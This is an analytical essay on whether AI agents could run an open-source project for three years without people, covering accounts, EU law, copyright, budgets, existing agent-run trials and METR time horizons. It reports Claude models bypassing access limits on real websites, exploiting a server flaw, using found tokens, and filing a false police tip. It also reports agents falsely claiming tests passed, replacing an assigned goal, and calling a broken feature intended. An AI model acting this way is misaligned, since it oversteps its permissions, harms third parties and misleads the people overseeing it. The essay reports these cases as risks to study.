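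AI assistants that answer questions well could also weaken a project. If users ask their own assistants for help and have them work around bugs, they stop filing issues. Malo and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Koren and colleagues, in which AI use of open-source code reduces the feedback and rewards that maintainers get from users. Agents maintaining a project would still need the feedback, though not the rewards. Without it, they might learn that users were leaving only when download counts fell.

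Inertia would help the agents keep users at first, because they would take over a name and release channel that programs already depend on, and many of those programs install new versions automatically. Most users of a small library couldn't name its maintainers today, so they might not notice that the maintainers had left. Large companies that check their suppliers would notice sooner, as would developers whose programs depend heavily on the library. Everyone else would probably find out when something went wrong and they looked for a person to contact.

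## Accounts, money and legal responsibility

Even a project whose agents never need help must formally have a person behind it, because the sites that host software require one. To get a release to users, agents need an account on a hosting site, the right to publish on a package registry, and often a signing key, which is a secret number used to prove that a release came from the project. The project may also need a domain name, servers, and a way to pay for all of this and for the models. If a release harms someone, that person will look for somebody to hold responsible.

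### Who may hold the accounts

Under GitHub's terms of service, which took effect on 27 April 2026, "You must be a human to create an Account". GitHub allows machine accounts, which run only automated tasks, but an individual human must set each one up, accept the terms on its behalf, provide an email address and take responsibility for what it does. GitHub's corporate terms define machine accounts in the same way, so a company also needs a person to register one.

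Larger projects on GitHub usually belong to an organisation, which is a shared workspace. At least one of its owners must be a personal account, and GitHub holds the owners responsible for everything done through the organisation. They must also cover GitHub's costs if their use of the site leads to a legal claim.

These rules don't require the owner to do anything from day to day. A person could create the organisation and a machine account, let the agents merge and release, and never log in again. GitHub gives at least 30 days' notice of material changes to its terms, on its website or by email, and treats continued use as agreement, so the agents' activity would bind the owner to terms that nobody had read. This arrangement could still fail because GitHub may suspend any account at any time without giving a reason. An agent could write the appeal, but GitHub's contract is with the owner.

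Under GitHub's terms, anyone who uses its own AI features, such as Copilot, is responsible for reviewing, testing and validating the output before use. This is awkward for a project without people. An owner could argue that reviewing agents and CI do this, but it is unclear from the terms whether that is enough.

Package registries also tie the right to publish to accounts. npm, which GitHub owns, and PyPI, the main registry for Python libraries, both let a project publish directly from a CI job without a stored password, once someone with an account has approved the job. Attackers can also take over neglected accounts. In 2022 an attacker gained control of ctx, a small Python library, by registering the expired domain of its maintainer's email address and resetting the password. Agents could renew a domain on time if the payment goes through.

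### What the EU asks for

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU. Manufacturers, the people or companies that market a product under their own name, have the heaviest duties. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product or a severe security incident. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* also lists a fuller notice due within 72 hours and a final report due within 14 days. For a vulnerability, the 14 days start when a fix becomes available.

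Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They would therefore start to apply one year into a three-year trial that began in December 2026.

Many open-source projects aren't covered as manufacturers because, as the European Commission explains, providing free and open-source software doesn't count as a commercial activity if its manufacturer makes no money from it. The act created a category with lighter obligations, the open-source steward, for organisations that support such software. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. According to Rybczynska's *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*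 (2025), a steward can be a foundation, another nonprofit or a company. It must document a security policy and, according to OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook*, report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. The act exempts stewards from its fines.

Whether a project with no responsible person could comply depends on who benefits from it:

- A small library that earns nothing and has no organisation behind it has almost no duties under the act, so there is little to comply with.
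- If a company or foundation pays for the agents over several years, it could well be a steward. A group of agents can't be one, because it isn't a legal person.
- If the sponsor sells the software, it is a manufacturer with the full set of duties.

In the second and third cases, agents could do most of the work. They could draft the security policy, watch for attacks and send an early warning in the middle of the night, when many companies would struggle to reach anyone. The sponsor would still be responsible for what the agents sent. It is unclear when the 24 hours would begin if an agent had read a report of an attack but no person had, though a regulator would probably not accept that the company was unaware.

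The act could affect even the small library indirectly. Companies that build the library into their products count as manufacturers under the act, which requires them to check the components they use. They may prefer a library with someone who can answer their questions.

### Who owns code that no person wrote

An open-source licence is permission from the copyright owner to use the code on certain conditions, so nobody can enforce those conditions if the code has no copyright owner.

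In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that copyright requires human authorship and that prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of what a model produces. A person can still hold copyright in the parts they wrote and in their creative selection or arrangement of generated material. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in March 2025, a federal appeals court also held that copyright requires a human author, after Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

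Programmers who use agents can claim authorship of some of the resulting code. There is little basis for that claim in a human-free project, because no person even writes the prompts after the handover. Anyone in the United States is therefore probably free to copy the new code, though other countries may treat it differently.

Code that people wrote before the handover stays under copyright, usually held by its many contributors. Its share of the codebase shrinks as the agents work. If they replaced 20% of the remaining human-written lines each year, about half (0.8³ = 51%) would be left after three years.

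How much this matters depends on the licence. Permissive licences let people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the copyright notice, so users would hardly notice the difference. Copyleft licences, such as the one Linux uses, require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. A company could take the agent-written parts of a copyleft project, improve them and keep the result secret. One of the human copyright holders would have to sue to stop it from doing the same with the older parts.

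Weak copyright would also protect users from the kind of licence change that led to OpenTofu and Valkey, because the sponsor of an agent-run project would have much less power to restrict use of the code, at least the parts written since the handover.

Agents could also infringe copyright. Cuadron and Gupta found that models can reproduce some public code almost word for word. If an agent added such code to a project with an incompatible licence, the account's owner would be responsible, because GitHub requires whoever posts content to have the right to license it. Agents could catch close copies by comparing each change with public code before merging it.

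### A three-year budget

Agents need paid models, and there are few published figures on the cost of long maintenance work. A run of SWE-Milestone costs about $500, which is about $5 per milestone if spread over all 98 milestones, or about $36 if spread over the 14 in an average project. The budget below uses the higher figure because agents in a real project also have to work out what to do.

Suppose a mid-sized project makes 10 substantial changes a month, including updates for changed dependencies, and receives 50 issues and 5 security reports. Each change needs two attempts and a review, and each of these three steps costs as much as a milestone. Handling a security report costs the same, and handling an issue costs a quarter as much. These quantities are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

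| Work | Number in three years | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | 360 | $108 | $38,880 |
| Issues | 1,800 | $9 | $16,200 |
| Security reports | 180 | $36 | $6,480 |
| All | | | $61,560 |

That comes to $1,710 a month. The total over three years is roughly what a typical US software developer earns in half a year. Hosting adds little, since GitHub hosts public repositories for free.

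Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

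If the price falls 13-fold a year, it falls by about 19% a month, since 13^(−1/12) ≈ 0.81. The three-year total is then $1,710 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81³⁵), or about $8,900. The table compares this total with those for a slower decline, no decline, and a project that spends more each year.

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls 13-fold a year | $8,200 | $630 | $50 | $8,900 |
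| Price falls 4.7-fold a year | $11,100 | $2,400 | $500 | $14,000 |
| Price stays the same | $20,520 | $20,520 | $20,520 | $61,560 |
| Price per job stays the same, and the work doubles each year | $20,520 | $41,040 | $82,080 | $143,640 |

The $50 for the third year isn't a realistic budget, because it would buy only the quality of early 2026. The best agent then scored 38% on SWE-Milestone, which isn't good enough to run a project alone. A sponsor would probably keep switching to the newest models, which cost much more than older ones. Lower prices also lead to more use. Agents could review each change ten times instead of once, or scan the whole codebase for vulnerabilities every night, and outsiders with cheap agents would send more issues and security reports. If the price fell 13-fold and the agents did 20 times as much work, the bill would rise by about half.

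AI companies' spending has followed this pattern. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending includes training new models, so the parallel is loose.

The benchmarks also use questions with short, checkable answers. A reader's comment on the article argues that the cost of finished work includes retries, checks and a person's approval, and that this total probably falls much more slowly than the cost of the model's answer. Another comment points out that AI companies are losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the decline in prices. If they stopped, a project with a fixed budget could run out of money halfway through its three years.

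Even the highest total in the table is small for a company that depends on the software, but a volunteer might not be able to pay it. Someone must also keep the payments going, since a credit card can expire within three years and GitHub makes the account holder responsible for providing a valid one.

### Why operators restrict what agents can reach

An agent with permission to publish releases could publish a harmful one, so its operators have to decide how much access to give it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that some Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool, all on real websites.

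On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Claude's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they hadn't forbidden it to fill in forms.

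Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The company told the police on 7 October, according to the department's statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), or on 8 October, according to a note in Anthropic's report.

The other cases are closer to what could go wrong in a software project. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for an analysis but couldn't reach it. It found a script there that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw that let it run commands. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens, which act like passwords, in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when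 it should have stopped.

The persistence that helps an agent fix a failing build could also lead it to bypass a security check. If a release containing an urgent fix failed the check, for example, the agent might find an old publishing token in a log file and use it to release the fix anyway, even without intending harm.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that, as far as it knows, none involved customer data. Its report doesn't give the share of runs in which they occurred, so it can't be used to estimate how often a project's agents would misbehave. In response to the cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, moved some evaluations offline, and began moving its internal agents to centrally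 managed systems with stronger containment. The company acknowledged that training models to behave well isn't enough by itself, at least in the short term.

Agents in a public project need internet access to read issues, download dependencies and publish. The project can still give each agent only the passwords its task requires, as Vercel does. A CI job can hold the signing key and sign only releases that have passed every check, provided the agents can't change the checks or the job. This restriction also means that no agent can update the checks when they become outdated.

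The 72 days also show that monitoring can be slow, even at Anthropic, which makes the model and employs people to study its behaviour. Anthropic's staff could close the gap in its instructions once they had found it, but the owner of a human-free project writes the rules at the handover and can't correct them for three years.

### An owner who never touches the project

A person or company could meet most of these needs in advance and then leave the project alone, but under each arrangement some event would require the owner to return.

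| Need | What the owner can arrange beforehand | What could force the owner to act |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | An organisation and a machine account | GitHub suspends an account |
| Publishing and signing | One approved CI job that holds the key | The key leaks, or a registry changes its rules |
| Money | Automatic payments with a monthly limit | A card expires, or costs exceed the limit |
| Domain name | Registration for more than three years | Someone disputes the right to the name |
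| EU duties | A legal entity with a documented security policy | An authority wants an explanation from the entity |
| Liability for harm | Insurance | Someone sues |
| Enforcing the licence | Very little | Someone violates it |

Such a project would still be human-free if the owner only held the accounts and let the payments continue. The definition excludes people who write, review, make decisions or answer users, and an owner who is only named on a contract does none of these. The owner could also keep the power to shut the project down, as long as they didn't use it.

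Replacing an expired card is a borderline case. It involves no judgement about the software, but the decision to keep paying can determine whether the project survives. A fair trial would therefore set aside the full budget at the start. If a human raised the budget, gave an agent more access, or replied to a regulator for the project, the human-free period would end, even if the project continued without trouble.

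If there were a 10% chance each year of an event that only the owner could handle, the project would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting through three years without one. The owner would also have to accept legal responsibility for thousands of actions without checking any of them. A company that relies on the software might agree to that, but it would have the strongest reasons to step in when something went wrong.

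## The longest agent-run projects so far

Several developers and companies have kept agents working on the same project for weeks or months. In almost all of these trials, the owner stayed involved by choosing the work, approving changes or repairing the system when it broke. The table lists the trials closest to a three-year handover, longest first.

| Project | Length | What agents did | What people did | Users | Last reported state |
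|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WP Document Revisions, a WordPress plugin from 2011 | 18 months | Made 478 of the 756 commits in 2026 | Read every agent's change, made decisions, wrote some code | More than 2,000 websites | Busiest year ever (November 2026) |
| yoyo, a coding agent that rewrites itself | 179 days | Chose, wrote and committed changes, answered issues | Set it up; any later role is unclear | Number unknown | Several releases a day (August 2026) |
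| Dan Holloran's eight repositories | 5 months | Sorted issues, wrote and reviewed changes | Requested features, made decisions, approved every merge | Some; number unknown | Active (December 2026) |
| OpenAI's internal product | 5 months | Wrote all the code, did most of the review, often merged | Set priorities, checked outcomes | Hundreds inside OpenAI, some outside testers | In use (February 2026) |
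| Cursor's web browser | 1 week | Planned and wrote almost everything | Wrote and revised the instructions between runs | None intended | Buggy and incomplete (January 2026) |
| OpenLoop, a tool for collecting user feedback | 5 days | Wrote the code | Exchanged 165 emails with the agent, finished and launched it | Open to the public; number unknown | Live at the end of the trial |
| HeadlessTracker, a tool for tracking cryptocurrency holdings | 4 days | Ran development and releases | Supplied passwords, made one legal decision | 133 downloads | Published on npm on day 2 |
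| TheBotCompany's four test projects | Up to 63 hours each | Everything after the setup | Wrote the goals | None reported | Runs finished |
| Julien Déramond's ten or so repositories | First few days | Analysed issues, prepared fixes | Answered questions, reviewed, merged | Many, through Bootstrap | Active (October 2026) |

### A person approves every change

The WordPress plugin is the longest of these trials and has the clearest record of real users. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes how the project nearly stopped. Ben Balter wrote the plugin as a student, and the UK Ministry of Justice now builds its intranet on it. By 2023 Balter had almost given up on it, and it once went 14 months without a release. A volunteer, Neil James, kept it going. Both 2024 releases came out on days when a developer at the ministry asked for one.

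Balter argues that open-source projects die when catching up is harder than ignoring them, and that agents have made catching up easier. This argument fits the failures that Coelho and Valente traced to lack of time and lost interest. But the plugin didn't depend on agents alone. James made 138 commits in 2026, and 140 more came from other people and from bots that update dependencies. Balter also advises maintainers to make the decisions themselves.

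Dan Holloran's trial is more systematic. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026), agents maintain a blog, some small websites, three web apps with databases, and several other programs. They open pull requests from an account that can't approve or merge them. One run in November produced 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 within a few hours. If that means three hours, each one got about five minutes on average. The 92% merge rate is high, but some of the features were ones Holloran had requested, so the agents had to guess less about what the reviewer wanted.

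Maintenance at this speed can also harm users. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes AI-assisted work on modules in CPAN, the main collection of Perl libraries. The maintainer reviewed all 575 pull requests and published 58 releases, but some releases contained regressions that took days to deal with. Agents working without humans would need to notice and fix such regressions just as quickly.

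Julien Déramond maintains about ten repositories, including Bootstrap, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. After agents opened about 80 pull requests in eight days, Déramond concluded that review was the real limit. *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (Déramond, 2026) describes a system built around that limit. Agents prepare analyses and fixes and present one question at a time, and each repository has a cap on how many items can wait for an answer. For Bootstrap, agents post nothing without a maintainer's involvement. This keeps the queue manageable, but the work can't go faster than Déramond answers.

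### People set the direction

OpenAI's product ran for as long as Holloran's repositories did, but with much less human review. According to Lopopolo, few checks can block a merge there, because agents work so much faster than people that fixing a mistake later delays work less than waiting. That is a reasonable tradeoff for an internal test version, but it would be riskier for a library that other programs install automatically.

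Cursor's browser project left the most coordination to the agents themselves. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour, and Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that it needed no intervention once it had started. But people had shaped that week's run in advance. Lin blames the instructions for an early version's architecture, which could never have supported a full browser. For a later run, Cursor's researchers specified which libraries the agents must not use.

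That later run is also some of the best evidence that agents can recover from their own damage. Cursor's agents reorganised the whole codebase, left it badly broken for a while, and had it mostly working again within days. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, agents repaired only a minority of the tests that failed. Cursor's agents had far more time, and compiler errors showed them immediately when the code didn't build.

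The browser was still far from being a product. Cursor's Jonas Nelle said in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) that he wouldn't replace Chrome with it yet. Willison (2026) was surprised that agents had built something so capable this early, but didn't expect projects like it to compete with the major browsers any time soon.

Agents can also take over the manager's routine work. *Hi, I'm lotse. I'm an agent, and I wrote this post* (Zehentleitner, 2026) describes an agent that merged pull requests and planned launches for 27 agents and two people over two weeks, though it still referred some decisions to its owner. *What I Learned Letting AI Agents Run My Side Project* (Blake, 2026) describes a month in which agents did a project's daily work and the owner sometimes had to take control. Like ArtCraft, these trials show how much of a maintainer's time agents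 can save, but not what happens when the maintainer is gone.

### Projects said to run without people

People are often more involved in supposedly agent-run projects than the projects' descriptions suggest. According to OpenLoop's repository, AI agents built and manage the project, and no human wrote any of its code. But its owner was clearly managing it too. In an account on HackerNoon, the owner describes exchanging more than 165 emails with the agent in five days, running database commands by hand, and doing the last 5% of the work in sessions with a stronger model.

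HeadlessTracker comes closest to the handover in the forecast question, because its agent, Hex, took over existing code with 317 tests. According to Hex in *Week 1*, the owner still decided that the project needed a legal disclaimer before anything else became public, and supplied a token for publishing on npm. Hex then waited two days for another token, to put a web page online, before switching to a service it could already use. Most of the 133 downloads came from a list that had included the project before the handover. Nobody filed an issue, which Hex notes could mean either that the program worked or that nobody reported its bugs.

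Other projects are active but show little sign of use. Product Hunt's *FULCRUMAXE* advertises a team of agents that merged 1,071 pull requests in 42 working days. Most of what they built was their own tooling, and the listing had one follower. DevForge's *We Built 11 Production-Ready CLI tools with Zero Human Developers* describes 11 command-line tools built and published by agents acting as chief executive, engineer, researcher and marketer. DevForge's own claim is the only evidence that no person reviewed the tools.

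The strongest candidate is yoyo, which began as an example program of about 200 lines. Every few hours it reads its own code, chooses an improvement, and commits the change if the tests pass. After 24 days it had grown to more than 31,000 lines, according to yologdev's *yoyo*. It also keeps a journal and replies to issues, as yologdev's *Grow Your Own Agent* explains. It was still publishing releases in late August 2026, with three tagged on day 179. yologdev's release notes for days 87 to 132 list new features and repairs, including a fix for a problem someone had reported in an issue.

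Six months of this is impressive, but yoyo has an easier job than most public projects. It chooses its own direction, and nobody has published how many people depend on it. The statement that no human writes its code doesn't rule out someone reviewing changes, adjusting its goals or fixing the schedule when it fails, any of which would make yoyo human-steered.

Research runs allow less human involvement but are much shorter. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems for Continuous Software Development*, tested a system called TheBotCompany on a chip simulator, a database, a Python interpreter and a compiler for the typesetting language LaTeX. People wrote the goals and did not intervene after that. The agents completed 164 milestones for about $1,500.

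The LaTeX compiler project ran the longest, at 62.9 hours. Its assigned goal was to produce PDF files bit-for-bit identical to another compiler's. The planning agent judged this impossible and changed the goal to making the pages look alike, measured pixel by pixel. The agent stopped at an average similarity of 99.21%, when it concluded it had run out of ideas. Lyu and colleagues count this as reaching the primary objective. The new goal was sensible, but in a project run without humans, nobody could object if agents replaced a goal that users cared about with one the agents could meet.

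More time didn't always help either. TheBotCompany spent 9.1 days on one benchmark problem and scored 62.9 out of 80 on the execution tests, while Claude Code, working as a single agent with the same model, scored 80. On another problem, TheBotCompany's agents spent about 120 work cycles late in the run on a bug they couldn't fix.

### How a harness carries work across months

A model can't keep months of work in its context, so a long-running harness stores everything important elsewhere and treats each session as temporary. Genesis, the system described in *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026), takes this idea furthest. Its short-lived agents propose changes, and only accepted changes become part of the project that later agents see. Over 120 hours and more than 1,000 sessions, the agents built a C compiler of about 250,000 lines for $44 in model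 charges.

Holloran's harness works in much the same way, though a person makes the final decision:

1. Five times a day, a small computer starts a script that loads the passwords, checks how much of the Claude subscription is left, and opens a new session.
2. This session, the orchestrator, reads a 544-line instruction file and lists the work in a fixed order. If a repository's main version fails its tests, that comes first. Pull requests that fail CI come next, followed by Holloran's review comments, open issues and ideas for improvements.
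3. The orchestrator gives each task to a worker, which is a separate agent with short instructions and a fresh copy of the repository.
4. The worker makes the change, runs the checks and revises its work until a separate reviewing agent replies "No issues found".
5. Once every CI check passes, the harness asks Holloran to review the pull request.
6. When something breaks in an instructive way, the orchestrator writes a note for later runs. After five months there were 98 notes.

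Other systems differ mainly in where they keep the notes and how they judge the work. Déramond's agents record tasks, questions and answers in a database, so a new session can continue if the old one ends. In TheBotCompany, every agent gets its own notes file at the start of each session, and a separate team checks completed milestones. Each time that team rejects the work, the number of cycles left for repairs halves, which prevents endless attempts. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) likewise separates the tests that agents use while coding from a later evaluation. It ran for more than 70 rounds over several days and produced a playable shooting game.

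Schedules and notes keep agents working, but not necessarily on the right things, because an agent starting a new session trusts whatever was written down in the last one.

### Memory that goes stale

OpenAI's team first put all its guidance for agents into one large file. Some rules became outdated, and the agents couldn't tell which ones still applied. The team replaced that file with one of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks now test whether those documents are current and correctly linked, and one agent regularly looks for descriptions that no longer match the code.

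Holloran found a similar problem, and some of the 98 notes correct earlier ones. *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (Holloran, 2026) describes a test that checks that every cross-reference in the instruction file leads to an existing section, because an agent that can't find the section will improvise. Such a test can catch a dead link but not an outdated rule. For example, a note about supporting an old version of Python for one important user of a library could stay correctly linked for years after that user had left.

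An accurate note can also be too narrow to prevent similar failures. In TheBotCompany's LaTeX project, the planning agent had recorded that a layout technique made paragraphs worse. It then tried the technique on section headings, and the similarity score fell from 97.88% to 97.51%. The agents undid the change and recorded the failure. Three milestones later, they tried the same technique on headings with different measurements, and it failed again.

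### Failures that look like success

Holloran's harness used a mode of Claude Code that stops background workers after ten minutes by default. Most tasks took longer, so workers were stopped before they opened their pull requests, but the run still returned an exit code of 0, which normally means success. Holloran raised the limit to 90 minutes and had the script search the log for the message that appears when workers are stopped.

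Logins also failed without an obvious error. The script searches its log for such failures, but it once raised a false alarm when a healthy run printed the script itself, including the search terms. OpenLoop's agent repeatedly mistook its working passwords for placeholders and asked the owner for new ones, when the real problem was elsewhere. In a project without humans, an expired login could stop every agent at once, including the one that was supposed to report it.

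Agents' reports are unreliable too. Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, describes two agents that made the same change on the same day. Both reported that the tests passed, but both changes failed in CI within minutes. One agent had read only the end of the test output. More often, agents had run the wrong checks. In one run, two of seven pull requests failed a duplicate-code test that the agents had skipped. Another change passed all 3,933 tests on Holloran's computer but failed in CI, which used a newer version of Node, the program that runs the code.

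Workers must now run exactly the checks that CI runs and paste the test program's line of result counts. Even a correct result can become outdated. One pull request passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 because someone had meanwhile published a security warning about a dependency.

These mistakes did little harm because CI checked the work independently of what the workers claimed. OpenLoop had no such check on whether its pages made sense. Its agent confirmed that the program built and the pages loaded, then reported success. But the feedback button on the homepage opened a panel with another button, which did nothing. The owner noticed and complained, and the agent replied that this was the intended behaviour. A project without humans would have to wait for a user to report such a fault, and would then need a way to give that report more weight than its own agents' judgement.

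### Collisions between agents

Cursor's first team of agents used a shared file to claim tasks. Each agent had to lock the file before editing it, so that no two could edit it at once. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as one to three would have. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Better instructions didn't solve this, so Lin changed the structure. One planning agent was responsible for the whole goal and gave parts of it to other planners, which created tasks for workers. Each worker had its own copy of the code, had no information about the wider system, and submitted one report when it finished. Hundreds of agents could work at the same time, though they sometimes edited the same files.

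Requiring every commit to be free of errors also caused trouble, because many agents would try to fix the same small mistake. Lin accepted a low, steady error rate, without giving a figure, and suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy before each release. Errors matter less in a browser without users than in a library with thousands of users, where the cleanup would have to catch nearly everything.

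Holloran prevents one kind of collision with a lock that allows only one run at a time. The 90-minute limit also helps. Scheduled runs are at least four hours apart, so a stuck run should end before the next one starts.

### The owner as the last safeguard

Holloran's agents can act without asking permission, so the harness limits what strangers can tell them. It hides pull request comments written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. Agents may work on an outsider's issue, but the harness won't publish the result automatically if it changes the CI settings, the list of dependencies or certain other sensitive files. This is sensible while Holloran is available. In a project without people, nobody would be there to publish such changes, and many legitimate bug reports would need them because the fault lies in a dependency.

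The harness is meant to contain an agent that a stranger has misled. Holloran acknowledges that it wouldn't stop an agent under an attacker's control, because all the agents share one user account on the computer. For months, Holloran was also logged in there as the human reviewer. A hijacked agent could have used that login to approve its own work, so the rule that only a person merges depended partly on no agent trying to use the login.

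People made most of the important repairs in these trials. Holloran writes that every comment in the startup script is there because something broke. Lin read the agents' logs and redesigned their roles, and Lopopolo's team worked out which tools or rules were missing before Codex added them. Agents recovered from some failures alone. When a command was missing in one of TheBotCompany's projects, the planning agent found another way to reach the database, and two sessions that ran out of time succeeded on the next attempt. Those agents were working around a fault in a harness that people had designed, and none of the published accounts describes agents redesigning a harness that had stopped working.

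### What forty project-months can show

If none of Holloran's eight repositories died in five months, that would be 40 project-months without a death. If the projects are independent and each has a monthly chance h of dying, called the hazard, then the chance of no deaths in n project-months is (1 − h)ⁿ. The highest hazard compatible with the result is usually defined as the value of h that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

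For 40 project-months, the limit is 3/40, or 7.5% a month. At that hazard, the chance of lasting three years is (1 − 0.075)³⁶, or about 6%. So five months without a death can't rule out that nearly all such projects would die within three years. Showing a 90% chance of three-year survival would take 1,020 project-months without a death, or more than ten years for eight repositories. Showing an even chance would take 156 project-months, or a little under 20 months for the same eight.

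The 6% is a worst case and a poor prediction. A monthly hazard of 5% would produce 40 clean project-months only 13% of the time, so the record is some evidence against hazards that high. But a hazard of 1.9%, which gives a project an even chance of lasting three years, would produce the same record 46% of the time, and a hazard of 0.3%, which gives it a 90% chance, would do so 89% of the time. The trial therefore does little to show which of these two lower hazards is closer to the truth.

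Even this assumes too much, because the repositories aren't independent. They share an owner, a computer, a subscription and one set of instructions. If Holloran lost interest or Anthropic closed the account, all eight could stop in the same month. A common correction for related cases divides their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of projects and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With a correlation of only 0.1, the eight repositories count as 8/1.7, or about 4.7, independent projects and provide about 23.5 project-months. The exact limit on the hazard is then 1 − 0.05^(1/23.5), or about 12% a month, and at that rate the chance of surviving three years is about 1%. If all eight would survive or fail together, they count as one project, and the limit rises to 45% a month.

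The count is also uncertain because Holloran mentions nine repositories in one post and eight in another. Using nine would change the limit from the simple calculation only slightly, to 6.7% a month.

Selection bias is a more serious problem, because people are more likely to write about a system that works than about one they abandoned after two weeks. Nobody knows how many were abandoned. The Wikipedia forks had the same bias. It would help if many different owners registered their projects before the agents started and reported every outcome. Several of the existing accounts also cover only a few days. Hex's ends on day four, which gave HeadlessTracker little time to fail.

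Finally, the 40 project-months measure how projects survive with Holloran reviewing them. Three of the 36 pull requests in the November run remained unmerged after those few hours, and Holloran doesn't say how they would have affected users. Yoyo's 179 days are the best evidence of survival without people, if nobody intervened. But six project-months without a death are still consistent with a monthly risk of death of up to about 39%. And since yoyo's number of users is unknown, those months show only that agents kept publishing releases.

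## What time-horizon measurements say about multi-year work

The longest runs so far cover months, so any forecast for three years has to extrapolate. People usually do this with time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. If METR's latest trend continues, models will be able to complete tasks that take a person three working years in early 2029. Agents might still be unable to maintain a project for three years at that point, because they do worse on real work than on METR's tests and maintaining a project isn't one long task.

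### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

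1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program grades each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task, and reads off the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

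The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can write as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In a spring 2026 analysis by METR, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. This corresponds to a β of about 0.6, which gives:

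| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 98% | About 1 minute |

The bottom row comes only from the formula. A METR note (2026) by one of the method's main authors says that measuring horizons at a 99% success rate would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole test had. The note also says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Publishing a release is probably one of those tasks for a project without people.

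METR's human baseline times come from people who have about five years of relevant experience but don't know the code in advance. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and an experienced maintainer would often be faster. They are a fairly apt baseline for a handover, because the agents would also be new to the code.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's test was becoming too easy to measure models reliably. METR had expanded it to 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and only five of those had measured human completion times. None was longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

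*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) therefore added new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. As a rough check, the best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is 4.2 months per doubling. This is a little slower than 3.6, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

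*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. The title also overstates the result, since 27 hours is about two thirds of a 40-hour week.

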